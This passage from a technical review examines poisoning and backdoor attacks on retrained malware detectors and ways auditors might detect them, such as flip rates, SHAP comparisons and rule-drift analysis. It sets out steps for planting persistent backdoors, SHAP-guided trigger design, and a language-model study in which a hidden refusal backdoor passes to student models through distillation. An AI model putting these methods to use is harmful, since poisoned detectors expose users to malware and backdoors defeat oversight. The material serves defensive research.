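| 8% | 7 | 8 | 14 | not within 24 |
| 16% | 4 | 10 | 14 | 19 |

A second detector, MaMaDroid, which uses more abstract features, recovered within the two years in every setting, although Drebin scored higher in nearly all the comparisons. So a better detector does not necessarily recover faster. The recovery rates in this experiment need careful reading because some cover very few months. MaMaDroid's rate is 100% in one setting, but its intercept there was month 24 of 24, so the rate covers only one month.

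Both experiments model an attacker who acts only once, before the detector is first trained. McFadden and colleagues list poisoning spread over time as an open question. They also assume that the labels obtained through active learning are correct and that the selected apps were not crafted to mislead the classifier. Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker could craft apps that active learning is likely to select. Even with correct labels, these apps could shift the classifier's decision boundary enough to let other malware through. Chen and colleagues call defending active learning against poisoning an open problem.

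An attacker who cannot edit the vendor's database can still flip labels indirectly. In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) added tiny malicious patterns to legitimate Android apps so that antivirus engines would classify the apps as malware. Any detector that takes its labels from those engines then trains on legitimate apps labelled as malicious.

### The never-poisoned twin

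Calculating an intercept or a recovery rate requires the clean model, which a real auditor does not have. To train one, the auditor would need the same data with the planted part removed or corrected, and an auditor who could identify the planted part would no longer need the clean model. In practice the auditor has a single curve and cannot tell how much higher it should have been.

Comparing a retrained detector with one trained without the latest batch is a poor test for poisoning, because it measures the benefit of fresh data and the harm of poison together. If the genuine new files in a batch add 0.04 to F1 and the planted ones subtract 0.03, the model trained with the batch scores 0.01 higher, and the update appears to have helped a little. The score drops only if the harm exceeds the benefit, and even then the cause could be files mislabelled by accident.

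To approximate a model trained on correct labels, the vendor can wait, submit the old training files to antivirus scanners again, and retrain on the newer verdicts. If the relabelled model performs much better than the original, the original labels were hurting performance. But labels can also be wrong without an attacker, so the auditor would have to look at which labels changed and for which kinds of file. This method can't detect clean-label poisoning, because correct labels stay the same when the files are scanned again.

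Cross-validation overestimates a detector's future performance, but Kan and colleagues accept it as an estimate of performance without drift. If a vendor cross-validates within each cycle's training data and also tests each model on the following months, the gap between the two scores reflects mostly drift. In Kan and colleagues' data, Drebin scored 0.85 in cross-validation and 0.50 on later months. A fall in the cross-validated score from one cycle to the next needs another explanation, such as wrong labels, because the training and test files come from the same period. If someone has flipped 8% of the labels at random, even a perfect model will disagree with 8% of them.

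A fall in the cross-validated score doesn't prove poisoning, because a harder mix of malware would also lower it. Poisoning can also leave the score steady. If the wrongly labelled files all share a pattern, as when Lan and colleagues added malicious patterns to goodware, the model can learn to associate that pattern with the wrong label. The held-out files carry the same pattern and wrong label, so the model's mistakes count as correct. An auditor can partly avoid this by testing on files with more reliable labels, but the vendor rarely has many of them.

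The auditor can also compare the new model's first month in service with the first months of earlier models. Drift has had little time to affect a model that is a few weeks old, so an unusually low score in the first month is more suspicious than the same score a year later. A low first month can still have an innocent cause, such as a large new malware family that arrives just after the release. In the experiments by McFadden and colleagues, a poisoned model's performance curve usually moved closer to the clean model's over the following months, so an auditor who waits for more data may find weaker evidence of poisoning.

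Availability poisoning can therefore show up on a curve when its effect is large compared with the vendor's usual month-to-month variation and appears as soon as the new version goes into service. A smaller effect can't be distinguished from that variation. Drebin's AUT fell by 0.21 between its first and second years without any attack, and McFadden and colleagues count a poisoned model as recovered when it trails its twin by 0.05.

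### Backdoors through repeated updates

An attacker who plants a backdoor wants the detector's performance curve to stay unchanged. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) require that the malware classifiers they attack still perform well in general.

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2025) studied whether frequent retraining would remove a backdoor, though with images and text, not malware. Continual learning means updating one model on a series of tasks without starting from scratch. In their main experiments, a network learned to recognise handwritten digits or photographs of objects. Two of the three image datasets had five tasks with two new classes each, and the third had ten tasks. The researchers used two network designs and six continual-learning methods, and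 planted the backdoor during the first task.

Ordinary backdoors faded because later training changed the weights they depended on. In one example, a network learned to classify a dog as a cat whenever a small patch was present. The network stopped attending to this trigger by the second task with a clean-label backdoor, and at the third and fourth tasks with two other established attacks.

Guo and colleagues then designed two backdoors that last. For the first, the attacker alters the code that computes the model's training error, and the vendor unknowingly uses that code for every task. For the second, the attacker controls the training of only one task and works as follows:

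1. The attacker estimates which neurons matter most for that task by checking how strongly the training error responds to each one.
2. The attacker adds a small value to the weights of those neurons and trains them on images that carry the trigger and a wrong label. In the main tests these were 5% of the first task's images.
3. Everyone else trains the later tasks normally. These tasks rely mostly on other neurons, so the altered ones change little. In one check, the neurons that mattered for the first task shifted by 0.05 on average over four more tasks, and randomly chosen neurons by 0.36.

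Across all 36 combinations of network, dataset and method, the second attack succeeded on an average of about 90% of images with the trigger, and never on fewer than 82%. In a text experiment with ten tasks, a network sorted newsgroup posts by topic. When a hockey post ended with a baseball player's name, the network classified it as baseball 93.4% of the time on average, and 85% of the time after the last task.

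The attacks had a modest effect on ordinary accuracy. Averaged over groups of methods, the change ranged from a loss of 5.2 points to a gain of 0.6. The loss was larger in some of the simplest tests, where accuracy on digits fell from 100% to 91%. A drop of that size would be easy to see beside a clean model on a benchmark that doesn't drift, but it would be much harder to attribute to an attack when a malware detector's accuracy can fall 20 points in a year.

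One comparison covered five backdoor attacks, two of them introduced in the same paper. On one sequence of photograph tasks, the three older attacks averaged success rates of 73% to 75% and weakened as training went on, while the two new ones averaged 90% and 92%. Accuracy on ordinary images was between 81% and 86% under all five attacks, close to that of a model with no backdoor. An auditor therefore could not have told from the accuracy curve whether a backdoor was present or had survived.

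These results apply only in part to malware detectors. Both lasting attacks need access to the training code or the model's weights, which an attacker who only uploads files does not have. They matter more to a vendor that builds on code or pretrained weights from a public repository. The tasks also differ from malware retraining, where the two classes stay the same but their contents shift. Ordinary backdoors faded in an experiment where each new task brought new, clean data, but many vendors add new files to a growing collection and train on all of it. Any planted files then stay in the training set and can reinstall the backdoor in every version. A vendor that trains only on the most recent year of files would lose the planted ones after a year, unless the attacker supplied more.

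The performance curve changes only when the attacker starts to use the backdoor, and then very little. For example, a detector that catches 800 of a month's 1,000 malicious files and raises 90 false alarms on 9,000 legitimate ones has an F1 of 0.847. If 20 of the malicious files carry the trigger, the detector misses all 20, including about 16 it would normally have caught, and F1 falls to 0.837. That drop is half the margin within which McFadden and colleagues, in their stricter experiment, treated a poisoned model as recovered. A test on files from before the attacker's campaign would show no drop.

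Even the small fall may not appear at first. If the antivirus products that supply the test labels also miss the attacker's malware, the test counts the backdoored detector's mistakes on it as correct. The score drops only after later scans correct the labels and someone reruns the test.

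## Comparing old and new models sample by sample

In the last example, about 16 of the 20 malicious files that carried a trigger went from detected to missed, but the monthly F1 fell by only 0.01. An auditor could have found these changes by running the old and new models on the same correctly labelled samples and examining every sample on which the verdicts differed. This is similar to regression testing, in which software engineers change a program and then rerun the tests that the previous version passed.

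### Negative and positive flips

A negative flip is a sample that the old model classified correctly and the new model gets wrong. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, studied such flips in image classifiers and measured them with the negative flip rate (NFR), the share of a test set that are negative flips:

NFR = (1/N) · Σ 1[old model right on sample i, new model wrong on it]

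N is the number of samples, and the bracket equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The positive flip rate (PFR) is the share of samples that the old model got wrong and the new one gets right.

The new model's correct verdicts are the old model's correct verdicts, minus the negative flips, plus the positive flips. If A stands for accuracy, then

A_new = A_old − NFR + PFR.

Researchers who study repeated updates use the word forgetting for a loss of accuracy on earlier data, measured from the best earlier model. When the previous model was the best so far, forgetting is A_old − A_new, and therefore

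forgetting = NFR − PFR.

*Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) derives this identity to show how accuracy can hide flips. Suppose the old model is right on 900 of 1,000 files. One update breaks 10 verdicts and repairs 30, while another breaks 80 and repairs 100. Both new models are right on 920 files and have a forgetting of −2%, meaning a gain, but the NFR is 1% for the first update and 8% for the second. The change in accuracy depends only on the difference between the two flip rates, and so does the change in any score built from monthly accuracy in the way AUT is.

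*Churning Out Machine Learning Models* (Krisiloff, 2019) describes a test at the security company FireEye on 1.1 million Windows files from 2017. Krisiloff trained a model on the files from January to August, retrained it after adding the files it misclassified in September and October, and compared the two versions on files from November and December. Accuracy rose from 99.10% to 99.33%, but the new version made 246 errors that the old one had not, an NFR of 0.12%. Since accuracy still rose by 0.23 points, the new version must also have corrected about 0.35% of the verdicts. Krisiloff recommends testing each update on large archives of files, partly because vendors keep lists of exceptions to correct a model's known mistakes, and those lists go out of date when the mistakes change.

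### Backward and forward tests

Ghiani and colleagues divide their data into three-month periods and update the model once per period. After update k, they calculate the NFR between the new model and its predecessor on each period. The backward test averages the rates for periods 1 to k, and the forward test averages the rates from period k onward.

In the backward test, drift can change a result only through the training set. Archived files don't change, so if the labels stay the same, a verdict on an archived file can change only because the model did. The model may have changed because of new training data, the loss of older training data, or chance in the training process.

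Signatures catch exact copies of known malware, but Ghiani and colleagues argue that old files still matter because a fairly small number of Android families dominate for years and keep appearing in slightly altered versions, which signatures miss. A model that stops detecting the archived samples may well miss the new versions too.

The forward test is closer to what customers will meet, but on release day the vendor has only the current period's samples, and their labels are the least settled. The vendor can run the rest of the test only later. A low forward flip rate also isn't always a good sign. A sample can be a negative flip only if the old model classified it correctly, so the rate can be low because the old model already missed much of the new malware.

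### How many flips occur without an attacker

Training the same model twice on identical data still produces flips. Yan and colleagues trained the same image network twice with different random starting values. Both copies were right on 78.3% of the test images, but they differed on 10.4% of them, so replacing one copy with the other gives an NFR of about 5.2%.

Ghiani and colleagues measured the rate for malware detectors on two Android collections. One, ELSA, has 67,500 legitimate and 7,500 malicious apps from 2017 to 2019, and the other comes from the *TESSERACT* study. They used 80% of the apps from each three-month period for training and 20% for testing, and they repeated every experiment five times. The main detector was a small neural network that used the same kind of features as Drebin. They included no attacker and assumed that the labels were correct.

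The simplest update continues training the old model on the new period's apps alone. In backward tests on ELSA, it had an NFR of 3.17% on malware and 0.48% on goodware. Since the detector caught about 84% of malware, an update lost nearly 4% of the malware its predecessor had caught. Training on all earlier data as well reduced the malware rate to 1.16%. Continual-learning methods are meant to avoid the burden of keeping all data, but some did slightly worse than the simple update. A-GEM, which stores a few old samples and uses them to guide each update, had a rate of 3.46%.

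On the *TESSERACT* collection, the flip rate was 2.92% with the simple update and 0.54% with training on all data. The rate also depends on the kind of model. On ELSA, 6.13% of malware flipped per simple update with a linear classifier, and 7.08% with a deeper network that reads an app's sequence of instructions. In a separate test, the detector had to name the malware family and learned ten new families at each update. Its flip rates ranged from 1.5% with all data kept to 18.9% with A-GEM.

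An NFR is easier to interpret when compared with the rate expected by chance. If the two models' errors were unrelated, the expected NFR would be (1 − E_old) · E_new, where E is a model's error rate. Yan and colleagues divide the observed NFR by the expected one and get about 30% for one image network trained twice. For the simple update on ELSA, if the old and new models both miss 16% of malware, the expected NFR is 13.4% and the ratio is about 24%. This correction is useful to an auditor because an unusually hard batch of malware raises the number of flips even without an attack.

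Kozak, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Updating Windows Malware Detectors*, studied updates made for a different reason, to resist evasion. Attackers can alter a malicious Windows program so that it still works but a detector classifies it as legitimate, for instance by editing its header or adding sections copied from legitimate software. A common defence is to train on such altered files, labelled as malicious. The old model was an ensemble of decision trees trained on files from 2006 to 2018, and for the update the team added 119,411 altered malicious files and 100,000 legitimate ones.

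Kozak and colleagues then tested the models on files first submitted to VirusTotal before 2022, with each model's threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of goodware. Retraining from scratch raised accuracy from 95.83% to 98.58%, but the new model missed 169 malicious files that the old one had caught and raised false alarms on 154 legitimate programs that the old one had passed. Training the existing model further gave nearly the same accuracy, 98.35%, with 31 newly missed malicious files and 56 new false alarms. They suggest that the new false alarms occurred because some altered malware closely resembles legitimate programs. A well-meant update therefore had the same kind of effect as the attack by Lan and colleagues, who made antivirus engines label legitimate apps as malware.

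The number of malware flips depended heavily on the threshold and the age of the files. The table gives the counts for retraining from scratch. For files dated 2022 or later, the team kept the thresholds it had set on the older files.

| False-alarm rate set on older files | Malware flips among 16,323 older files | Malware flips among 9,083 newer files |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 169 | 1,640 |
| 0.1% | 630 | 3,975 |
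| 0.01% | 2,305 | 2,520 |

At the 0.1% setting, the old model caught about 4,590 of the newer malicious files, and the updated model missed 87% of them, although nobody had poisoned the training data. Most of the test malware consisted of altered files, so these rates are probably higher than an ordinary update would produce, but an auditor who knew only the flip count could easily have suspected poisoning. Flip counts from two updates are comparable only if the false-alarm rate and the age of the test files are the same.

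### Training a model to flip less

A vendor can reduce natural flips by penalising them during training. Yan and colleagues call this positive congruent training. Their most effective version for a single model adds a second term to the usual training error:

classification error + λ · [α + β · 1(old model right)] · ½‖f_new(x) − f_old(x)‖²

Here f_new(x) and f_old(x) are the models' raw output scores on a training sample x, so the last factor grows as the new model's scores move away from the old model's. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each sample has weight α, plus β if the old model classified it correctly. For one image network, the penalty cut the NFR from 6.44% to 2.35% while the error rate stayed near 30%. Averaging the outputs of many separately trained networks cut the NFR further, to 1.70%, but needed about 16 times as many parameters.

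Ghiani and colleagues added the penalty to malware detectors, with α = 1 and β = 0.5. The table compares the simple update with and without the penalty.

| Test | Malware NFR without penalty | Malware NFR with penalty | Malware caught without penalty | Malware caught with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELSA, backward | 3.17% | 1.05% | 84.0% | 83.7% |
| *TESSERACT* data, backward | 2.92% | 1.75% | 84.9% | 81.3% |
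| ELSA, forward | 3.08% | 0.84% | 79.3% | 78.5% |
| *TESSERACT* data, forward | 2.09% | 0.76% | 70.8% | 61.9% |
| ELSA, deeper network | 7.08% | 3.35% | 76.3% | 63.9% |

On ELSA, the small network caught almost as much malware with the penalty as without it, and its F1 in the backward test rose from 84.5% to 86.5% because it raised fewer false alarms. But on the *TESSERACT* data, the penalty lowered the share of malware caught in the forward test by nine points. A model that stays close to its predecessor adapts less to new malware. Ghiani and colleagues accept this, and suggest that a vendor facing malware that quickly becomes obsolete might do better without the penalty.

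Krisiloff instead reduced flips by giving less weight in training to samples the old model had misclassified. New errors fell from 0.12% to 0.09% of the test files, and accuracy rose slightly, from 99.33% to 99.38%. He suspects some of the down-weighted samples had wrong labels. If he is right, the method should also weaken some label-flip poisoning, because a malicious file with a planted "goodware" label would be down-weighted if the old model classified it as malware. It would not help against clean-label poisoning, since the old model already classifies the planted goodware correctly.

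Kozak and colleagues avoided malware flips by leaving the old model in place. A second model, trained on altered malware, rechecks only the files that the old model labels harmless, so it can add detections but never remove one. With false alarms held at 1% on the older files, accuracy rose from 95.83% to 98.09%, and neither malware nor goodware flipped. On the newer files, accuracy rose only from 90.59% to 90.61%. Poisoning the second model could not make the system miss any malware that the old model detects. The drawback is that the old model's false alarms remain, as does any backdoor in it, although the second model might catch the malware that gets through.

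### Whether the penalty could preserve an old backdoor

The penalty rewards a new model for copying the old model's scores, so the new model may also copy a backdoor that an attacker planted in an earlier retraining cycle. This inference is based on how the penalty works and on experiments with images and text, because none of the malware studies above tested it.

The outcome probably depends on whether the new training data contains the trigger. Suppose the attacker keeps uploading harmless programs that carry it. The old model confidently scores these as benign, and the penalty pushes the new model towards the same scores. If analysts have also found some malware with the trigger and labelled it correctly, the label pushes the new model towards "malware" while the penalty pulls it back towards the old, wrong score. With the settings of Ghiani and colleagues, the penalty has a weight of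 1 on samples the old model got wrong and 1.5 on those it got right. Setting α to zero would stop the new model from copying old mistakes, but in their tests α accounted for most of the reduction in flips, and β mattered little unless α was small.

The old model's scores contain less information about the trigger if the new data doesn't include it. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (2022) uses this to repair image classifiers by training a model to copy a suspect model's outputs on clean images, which do not set off the backdoor. The ordinary backdoors that faded in Guo and colleagues' dog-and-cat example are consistent with this, because training there also used the old model's predictions as targets.

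An experiment with language models gives reason for caution. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained "teacher" models to refuse any request that contained a trigger, then trained "student" models on ordinary instructions with no examples of the backdoor. Students that learned from the teacher's written answers refused at most 3% of requests with the trigger. Students that matched the teacher's scores for each possible next word refused between 19% and 85.5%, depending on the models. The trigger consisted of words that were common in the students' training text, such as "name" and "many". Students that matched scores on sequences of numbers instead refused at most 9%.

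The penalty in positive congruent training also matches scores, which was the riskier of the two methods. The nearest equivalent in a malware detector would be a trigger made of several features that are each common in ordinary apps. The vendor is also worse off because the students started from models without a backdoor, whereas a detector that Ghiani and colleagues update starts from the old model's weights. The backdoor is therefore already there, and the penalty discourages change. A flip penalty can therefore probably carry an old backdoor forward, most easily when files with the trigger or parts of it keep arriving. It may also hinder a new attack, since it pulls the model away from planted labels that contradict the old model's verdicts.

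### One freed family among 10,000 samples

Suppose a vendor keeps an archive of 10,000 malware samples and updates its detector on new data alone. At the ELSA rate of 3.17%, about 317 samples flip from detected to missed at each update. If an attacker poisons the latest batch so that the new model classifies one family as goodware, and the archive contains 40 samples of that family, the total rises to at most about 357. It rises by the full 40 only if the old model caught all of them and none would have flipped anyway.

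Ghiani and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.56 percentage points around the 3.17%, which is 156 samples in this archive. The 40 extra flips are about a quarter of a standard deviation, and an attacker would have to free more than 300 samples from detection to push the total two standard deviations above the average. Part of the spread probably comes from the small test sets in ELSA, which contain only about 125 malicious apps per period. If every sample flipped independently at a fixed rate, the standard deviation would be only about 18 samples, and 40 more flips would be noticeable. But the rate is unlikely to be fixed, since each update brings different data, and the spread on the *TESSERACT* collection was even larger, at 2.00 points. A vendor therefore has to measure the variation in its own past updates.

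The vendor can easily remove some of the natural flips by training the new model several times with different random starting values and keeping only the samples that flip every time. This discards flips caused by chance in training and leaves those caused by the data, whether through drift, lost old samples or poison. A flip penalty also reduces the natural flips, to about 105 with a standard deviation of 36 on the ELSA figures, but it may suppress the effect of the poison too.

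Sorting the flips by family works much better than counting them. A family of 40 samples should lose one or two at the average rate, so a family that loses all 40 stands out. The method is weaker for small families, which are common. Among 1,000 families with one archived sample each, about 32 would lose their only sample in an ordinary update.

Catastrophic forgetting can produce the same result if the family was inactive during the three months of apps that the simple update uses. To check, the auditor can retrain on all the earlier data as well. If the new model still misses the family even though the training set contains correctly labeled samples of it, forgetting is a poor explanation. If the new model detects the family again, the cause is still unclear, because the old samples may have outweighed a small amount of poison. The auditor should then search the new batch for files that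 resemble the family but are labeled as goodware. Such files would explain the flips, but not whether an attacker planted them or the antivirus engines made a mistake.

These comparisons can't reveal a backdoor whose trigger doesn't occur in the archive, because the total stays at about 317 and no family stands out. Like the performance curve, a forward test can reveal the backdoor only after the attacker uses it, and only if the attacker's files are correctly labeled and the old model caught them.

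The auditor can combine flips with the trigger test described earlier by adding a candidate feature to each archived malware sample and looking for files that the old model still catches but the new one misses. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends the idea of a flip by counting losses of robustness after an update separately from losses of accuracy. Testing each of the 4,561 Android features that Haque and colleagues kept on 10,000 samples takes about 46 million predictions per model, which is feasible. But a trigger usually combines several features, and testing every pair takes about 104 billion predictions per model. To test larger combinations, the auditor needs a short list of suspicious features from some other source.

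## Comparing which features the old and new models rely on

Testing every pair of features as a possible trigger takes too many predictions, so an auditor can use feature attribution to choose a short list to test. An attribution measures how much one input feature contributed to one prediction. The auditor calculates attributions for the same file under the old and new models and looks for features whose contribution has changed. If the file is a negative flip, those features also help explain why the verdict changed.

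### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, is a widely used attribution method. It uses Shapley values from game theory, which divide a team's winnings among the players according to what each one adds. SHAP treats the features as the players and the model's output as the winnings.

Suppose a detector outputs the probability that an app is malware, and its output averages 0.10 over a reference set of apps. For one app, the average rises to 0.40 given only that the app can send text messages, and to 0.20 given only that it contains a certain web address. With both facts, the output is 0.90. The text-message permission therefore adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.70 if it comes second, and its SHAP value is the mean, 0.50. The web address adds 0.10 or 0.50, so its SHAP value is 0.30. The two values and the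 starting 0.10 add up to 0.90.

With M features, the SHAP value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features, and f(S) is the average output when the model knows only the features in S. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. A positive value pushes the verdict towards malware and a negative value towards goodware.

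*Understanding Update of Machine-Learning-Based Malware Detection by Clustering Changes in Feature Attributions* (Fan, Shibahara and colleagues, 2021) uses SHAP to compare two versions of a detector because SHAP has a property called consistency. If a model changes so that a feature has a larger effect on the output, the feature's SHAP value cannot fall. With some other popular methods, a feature could matter more to the new model and still receive a smaller value. A file's SHAP values and the model's starting average also add up to the file's score, so changes in the SHAP values account for the whole change in score, apart from any change in that average.

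The auditor should use the same reference set for both models, because a different set shifts the starting average and the values that depend on it. Credit can also move between features that nearly always occur together. For example, if a library adds ten API calls to every app that includes it, two models trained on the same files with different random starts may rely on different calls. Comparing two such models first would show the auditor how much change to expect from chance.

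### Grouping samples by what changed

For each sample, Fan and colleagues calculate every feature's SHAP value under the old model, v₁, and under the new one, v₂. They score the change as

I = (v₂ − v₁ ± 0.01) / (min(|v₁|, |v₂|) + 0.01),

where the sign before the first 0.01 matches the direction of the change. The score is large only when one value is far from zero and the other is close to it. A feature whose value rises from 0.005 to 0.200 scores 13.7, while one that rises by the same amount from 0.100 to 0.295 scores 1.9.

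For each sample, they then list the features whose scores pass a cut-off in either direction, and group samples with similar lists. Two samples count as similar if at least half of all the features on their two lists appear on both. The clustering algorithm, DBSCAN, needs at least five similar samples to start a group. They keep only the groups whose average prediction changed, and show the engineer the features with the highest average scores in each, up to ten.

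They tested the method on Android apps dated 2016 to 2018, about 10% of them malware, using the same kind of features as Drebin. The detector was a random forest trained on a year of apps, about 3,800 legitimate and 420 malicious. In each of three updates, they replaced the older six months of training data with the next six months, retrained, and tested the new model on the six months after that.

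The researchers prepared four versions of the new data for each update. One was unbiased and drew equally from every month, one drew only on the latest month, one took its malware from only three major families, and one used only malware that more than 20 antivirus products had detected. The table shows the results of update 1. AUC, which is unrelated to AUT, is the probability that the detector scores a random malicious file above a random legitimate one. Net corrections are the number of verdicts that became right minus the number that became wrong, out of about 220 samples.

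| New data in update 1 | AUC in cross-validation | AUC on the next six months | Clusters | Net corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.972 | 0.943 | 5 | 103 |
| Latest month only | 0.973 | 0.951 | 4 | 122 |
| Three malware families | 0.981 | 0.931 | 3 | 31 |
| Easily detected malware | 0.981 | 0.916 | 3 | 25 |

Training on easily detected malware gave the joint highest score in cross-validation and the lowest on future apps, where the old model already scored 0.910. If the new malware is easy to detect, so are many of the files that cross-validation holds out. The three-family and easily detected versions showed the same reversal in the other two updates. In update 2, the model trained on easily detected malware scored 0.973 in cross-validation, against 0.952 for the unbiased version, but on future apps it scored 0.873, below the 0.893 of the model it would have replaced.

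The SHAP comparison gave better warnings, but not in every respect. Fan and colleagues treat a small number of clusters as a sign that the model has learned only a few malware families. By that measure they fault the unbiased version of update 2, which produced one cluster, while the three-family version produced three. Yet the unbiased version raised the score on future apps from 0.893 to 0.927.

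Clusters whose verdicts went from right to wrong were more informative, but only the three-family versions produced any. In the cluster from update 2, the SHAP values of nine of the ten listed features fell to zero. They included components with names beginning *com.qihoo.util* and *blue.sky.vn*, and an authorisation screen from Alipay's software kit. Fan and colleagues attribute the wrong verdicts to the new model's failure to learn these features.

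The clusters also pointed to features that an engineer could easily overlook. One cluster in the unbiased version of update 1 consisted mainly of functions for NFC, the short-range radio used for contactless payment. An engineer using the ordinary SHAP ranking would have had to read down to the 109th feature to find all of that cluster's top five. Fan and colleagues have yet to test whether the lists help real operators.

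### What a poisoned update would look like

None of these updates contained an attack. The three-family updates come closest, because an attacker who made a detector miss one family would also produce a cluster of malware whose verdicts went from right to wrong. The direction in which feature values change is a partial clue to the cause. When a family drops out of the training data, the values of its features should fall towards zero, as most did in the example. If the training data instead contains files from the family labelled as goodware, the values may become negative. But this can also happen when honest developers adopt those features. A negative value is therefore a reason to look for files labelled as goodware that carry the feature, though it doesn't show how they got into the training data.

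The scoring formula gives such reversals too little weight. A feature whose value goes from 0.10 to −0.10 has turned from a sign of malware into an equally strong sign of goodware, but it scores only −1.9. The features in the example clusters that Fan and colleagues show have average scores of at least 3.2 in magnitude. An auditor looking for poisoning should also rank features by the difference, v₂ − v₁.

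The published method would probably miss a clean-label backdoor. Both models are likely to classify the planted files correctly, so the final step would discard any cluster those files formed. All the clusters in the experiment consisted of malware. To find a backdoor, the auditor would have to omit the final step, run the method on the goodware in the new batch, and look for features that the old model did not use and that have strongly negative values in the new model.

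The batch would also have to be large. Poisoning 0.01% of the goodware was enough for Tian and colleagues. At that rate, a batch needs 50,000 legitimate files to contain the five planted files that DBSCAN requires.

Attackers can also use SHAP, as Severi and colleagues did to design their triggers. They chose either features with SHAP values near zero, where the model has little confidence, or features that already pushed strongly towards goodware. A trigger made from the second kind may change attributions only slightly. If the old model contains the same backdoor, comparing the two models may show no change.

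When the trigger's features appear in a cluster, testing them takes little compute. A list of ten features has 1,023 possible combinations, and adding each combination to 10,000 archived malware samples takes about 10 million predictions.

### How much attributions change without an attacker

Some turnover in the important features is normal. Haque and colleagues calculated SHAP values for a neural network on Android apps from each month between 2013 and early 2025, and compared the 100 most important features in consecutive months. They measured the Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with nothing in common. It stayed close to 0.9, so two consecutive lists shared only about 18 features. Sampling noise probably accounts for part of this, since they used only 100 test apps a month and the apps changed each month. Fan and colleagues remove the difference between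 apps by scoring the same apps under both models. On the older API Graph collection, Haque and colleagues' lists became more alike over time.

Importance scores are steadier when related features are combined. *McNdroid* (2026), another Android benchmark covering 2013 to 2025, adds up SHAP values by group. As the test apps got further from the training data, web domains, permissions and restricted API calls remained the most important groups of features taken from an app's code and settings, although their shares varied. However, a trigger made of a few API calls would hardly affect its group's total.

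New features also appear constantly. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Is It Overkill?*, measured how much they matter, using about 311,000 Android apps from 2015 to 2021. They distinguished feature-space drift, where new samples introduce unseen features, from data-space drift, where the distribution of existing features changes. They retrained a neural network every month on the latest three months of apps. One version kept the 20,000 features selected at the start of 2015, and the other selected a new set of 20,000 each month.

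The number of distinct features in the collection grew from about 100,000 to 3.6 million, an average of more than 40,000 new ones a month. Yet the version with fixed features and the version with updated features had almost the same F1 for seven years, and the fixed features did slightly better towards the end. By then, only about 2,100 of the original 20,000 features still occurred in any recent app. The result was the same for Windows files from 2017 and 2018. Updating the features helped only when a detector trained on labels it had generated itself, which were less accurate.

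So a new feature is not suspicious in itself. A high weight isn't either, because in the last three months of Android data, the newly selected features had on average 13 times the weight of the ones they replaced.

These results also suggest a defence, although Chen, Zhang and colleagues did not test it against an attacker. A vendor that freezes its feature set seems to lose little accuracy, and an attacker can no longer build a trigger from a feature invented for the purpose. This protects EMBER-type Windows detectors less, because they hash millions of strings into a fixed number of slots, and a new string still changes the value in some slot. Hashing also makes attributions harder to interpret. If an attribution points to a slot named *lib_hash_3*, the analyst has to find out which of many possible library names caused the change.

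### Explaining drift with rules and extra models

Kalný and colleagues compared readable rules instead of attributions. They trained small decision trees, each equivalent to a set of if-then rules, on successive two-month windows of Windows files, using ten features and six large malware families. They weighted each feature by how often it occurred in the rules, measured how far the weights moved between windows, and checked whether that movement was associated with a change in accuracy in the next window.

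For trees that separated two similar families, the best measure had an average correlation of 0.42 with the change in accuracy, but individual results ranged from 0.09 to 0.81. For trees that separated one family from goodware, another measure had a correlation of 0.8 for the family *wacatac* and −0.85 for *cosmu*. A large change in the rules is therefore hard to interpret unless the auditor knows how that family usually behaves.

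In *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis*, Jurečková and Jureček (2026) created drift artificially by using an automated tool to alter files from six Windows malware families until a detector classified them as goodware. They then learned one set of rules from the original files and another from the altered ones, and measured how often the two sets disagreed about the same samples. They set a threshold halfway between the usual disagreement within a family and the disagreement with its altered version. This threshold gave the right answer in 92.08% of 480 runs, which is probably optimistic because they derived it from the same experiments.

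The altered files imitate an adversary's work, but they count as drift in the study. If someone had planted them in a training feed, the rules would have changed in the same way.

The drift detector CADE explains why a single sample looks new, whereas *Towards Explainable Drift Detection and Early Retrain in ML-based Malware Detection Pipelines*, by Tripathi, Gomes and Botacin, explains alarms about a whole stream of samples. They argue that errors can increase because the samples have changed, or because the boundary between malware and goodware was wrong from the start, for example after training on too little data. To separate these cases, they train an additional model for each class to recognise the samples the main detector already classifies correctly. They attach alarms to the main detector's overall errors, its errors in each class, and the additional models.

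If errors increase in one class while its additional model still recognises the samples, the decision boundary is at fault. If the additional model's alarm also goes off, the samples have changed. If only the overall alarm goes off, it is a false alarm. In 5,000 runs on Drebin's data, the alarms never occurred in a combination that the scheme rules out. Boundary faults became rarer as the detector received more training data, which fits the explanation.

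The scheme has no category for poisoning, and it assumes that labels are correct and arrive immediately. A detector retrained on wrongly labelled files could have a misplaced boundary even though malware had not changed, so the alarms would probably indicate a boundary fault, as they do after training on too little data. That result would count against drift but would not distinguish an attack from a poor training set. If later malware files were labelled as goodware, they would fit the goodware model poorly, and the alarms would wrongly indicate that goodware had changed.

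### A planted trigger or a new library

If a feature the old model did not use is a strong sign of goodware in the new one, the cause could be a planted trigger or a new library, packer or compiler. Packers compress or encrypt programs, which hides the programs' own features and gives many unrelated programs the same outer layer. A compiler leaves similar marks on every program it builds.

A platform's rules can also change features. Tripathi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the permission to send text messages became less common in Android malware because the app store stopped accepting apps that requested it.

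Filters for unusual files work better against careless attackers than careful ones. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) found that filters removed most planted files when the trigger used rare values but missed most of them when the values resembled those in ordinary goodware.

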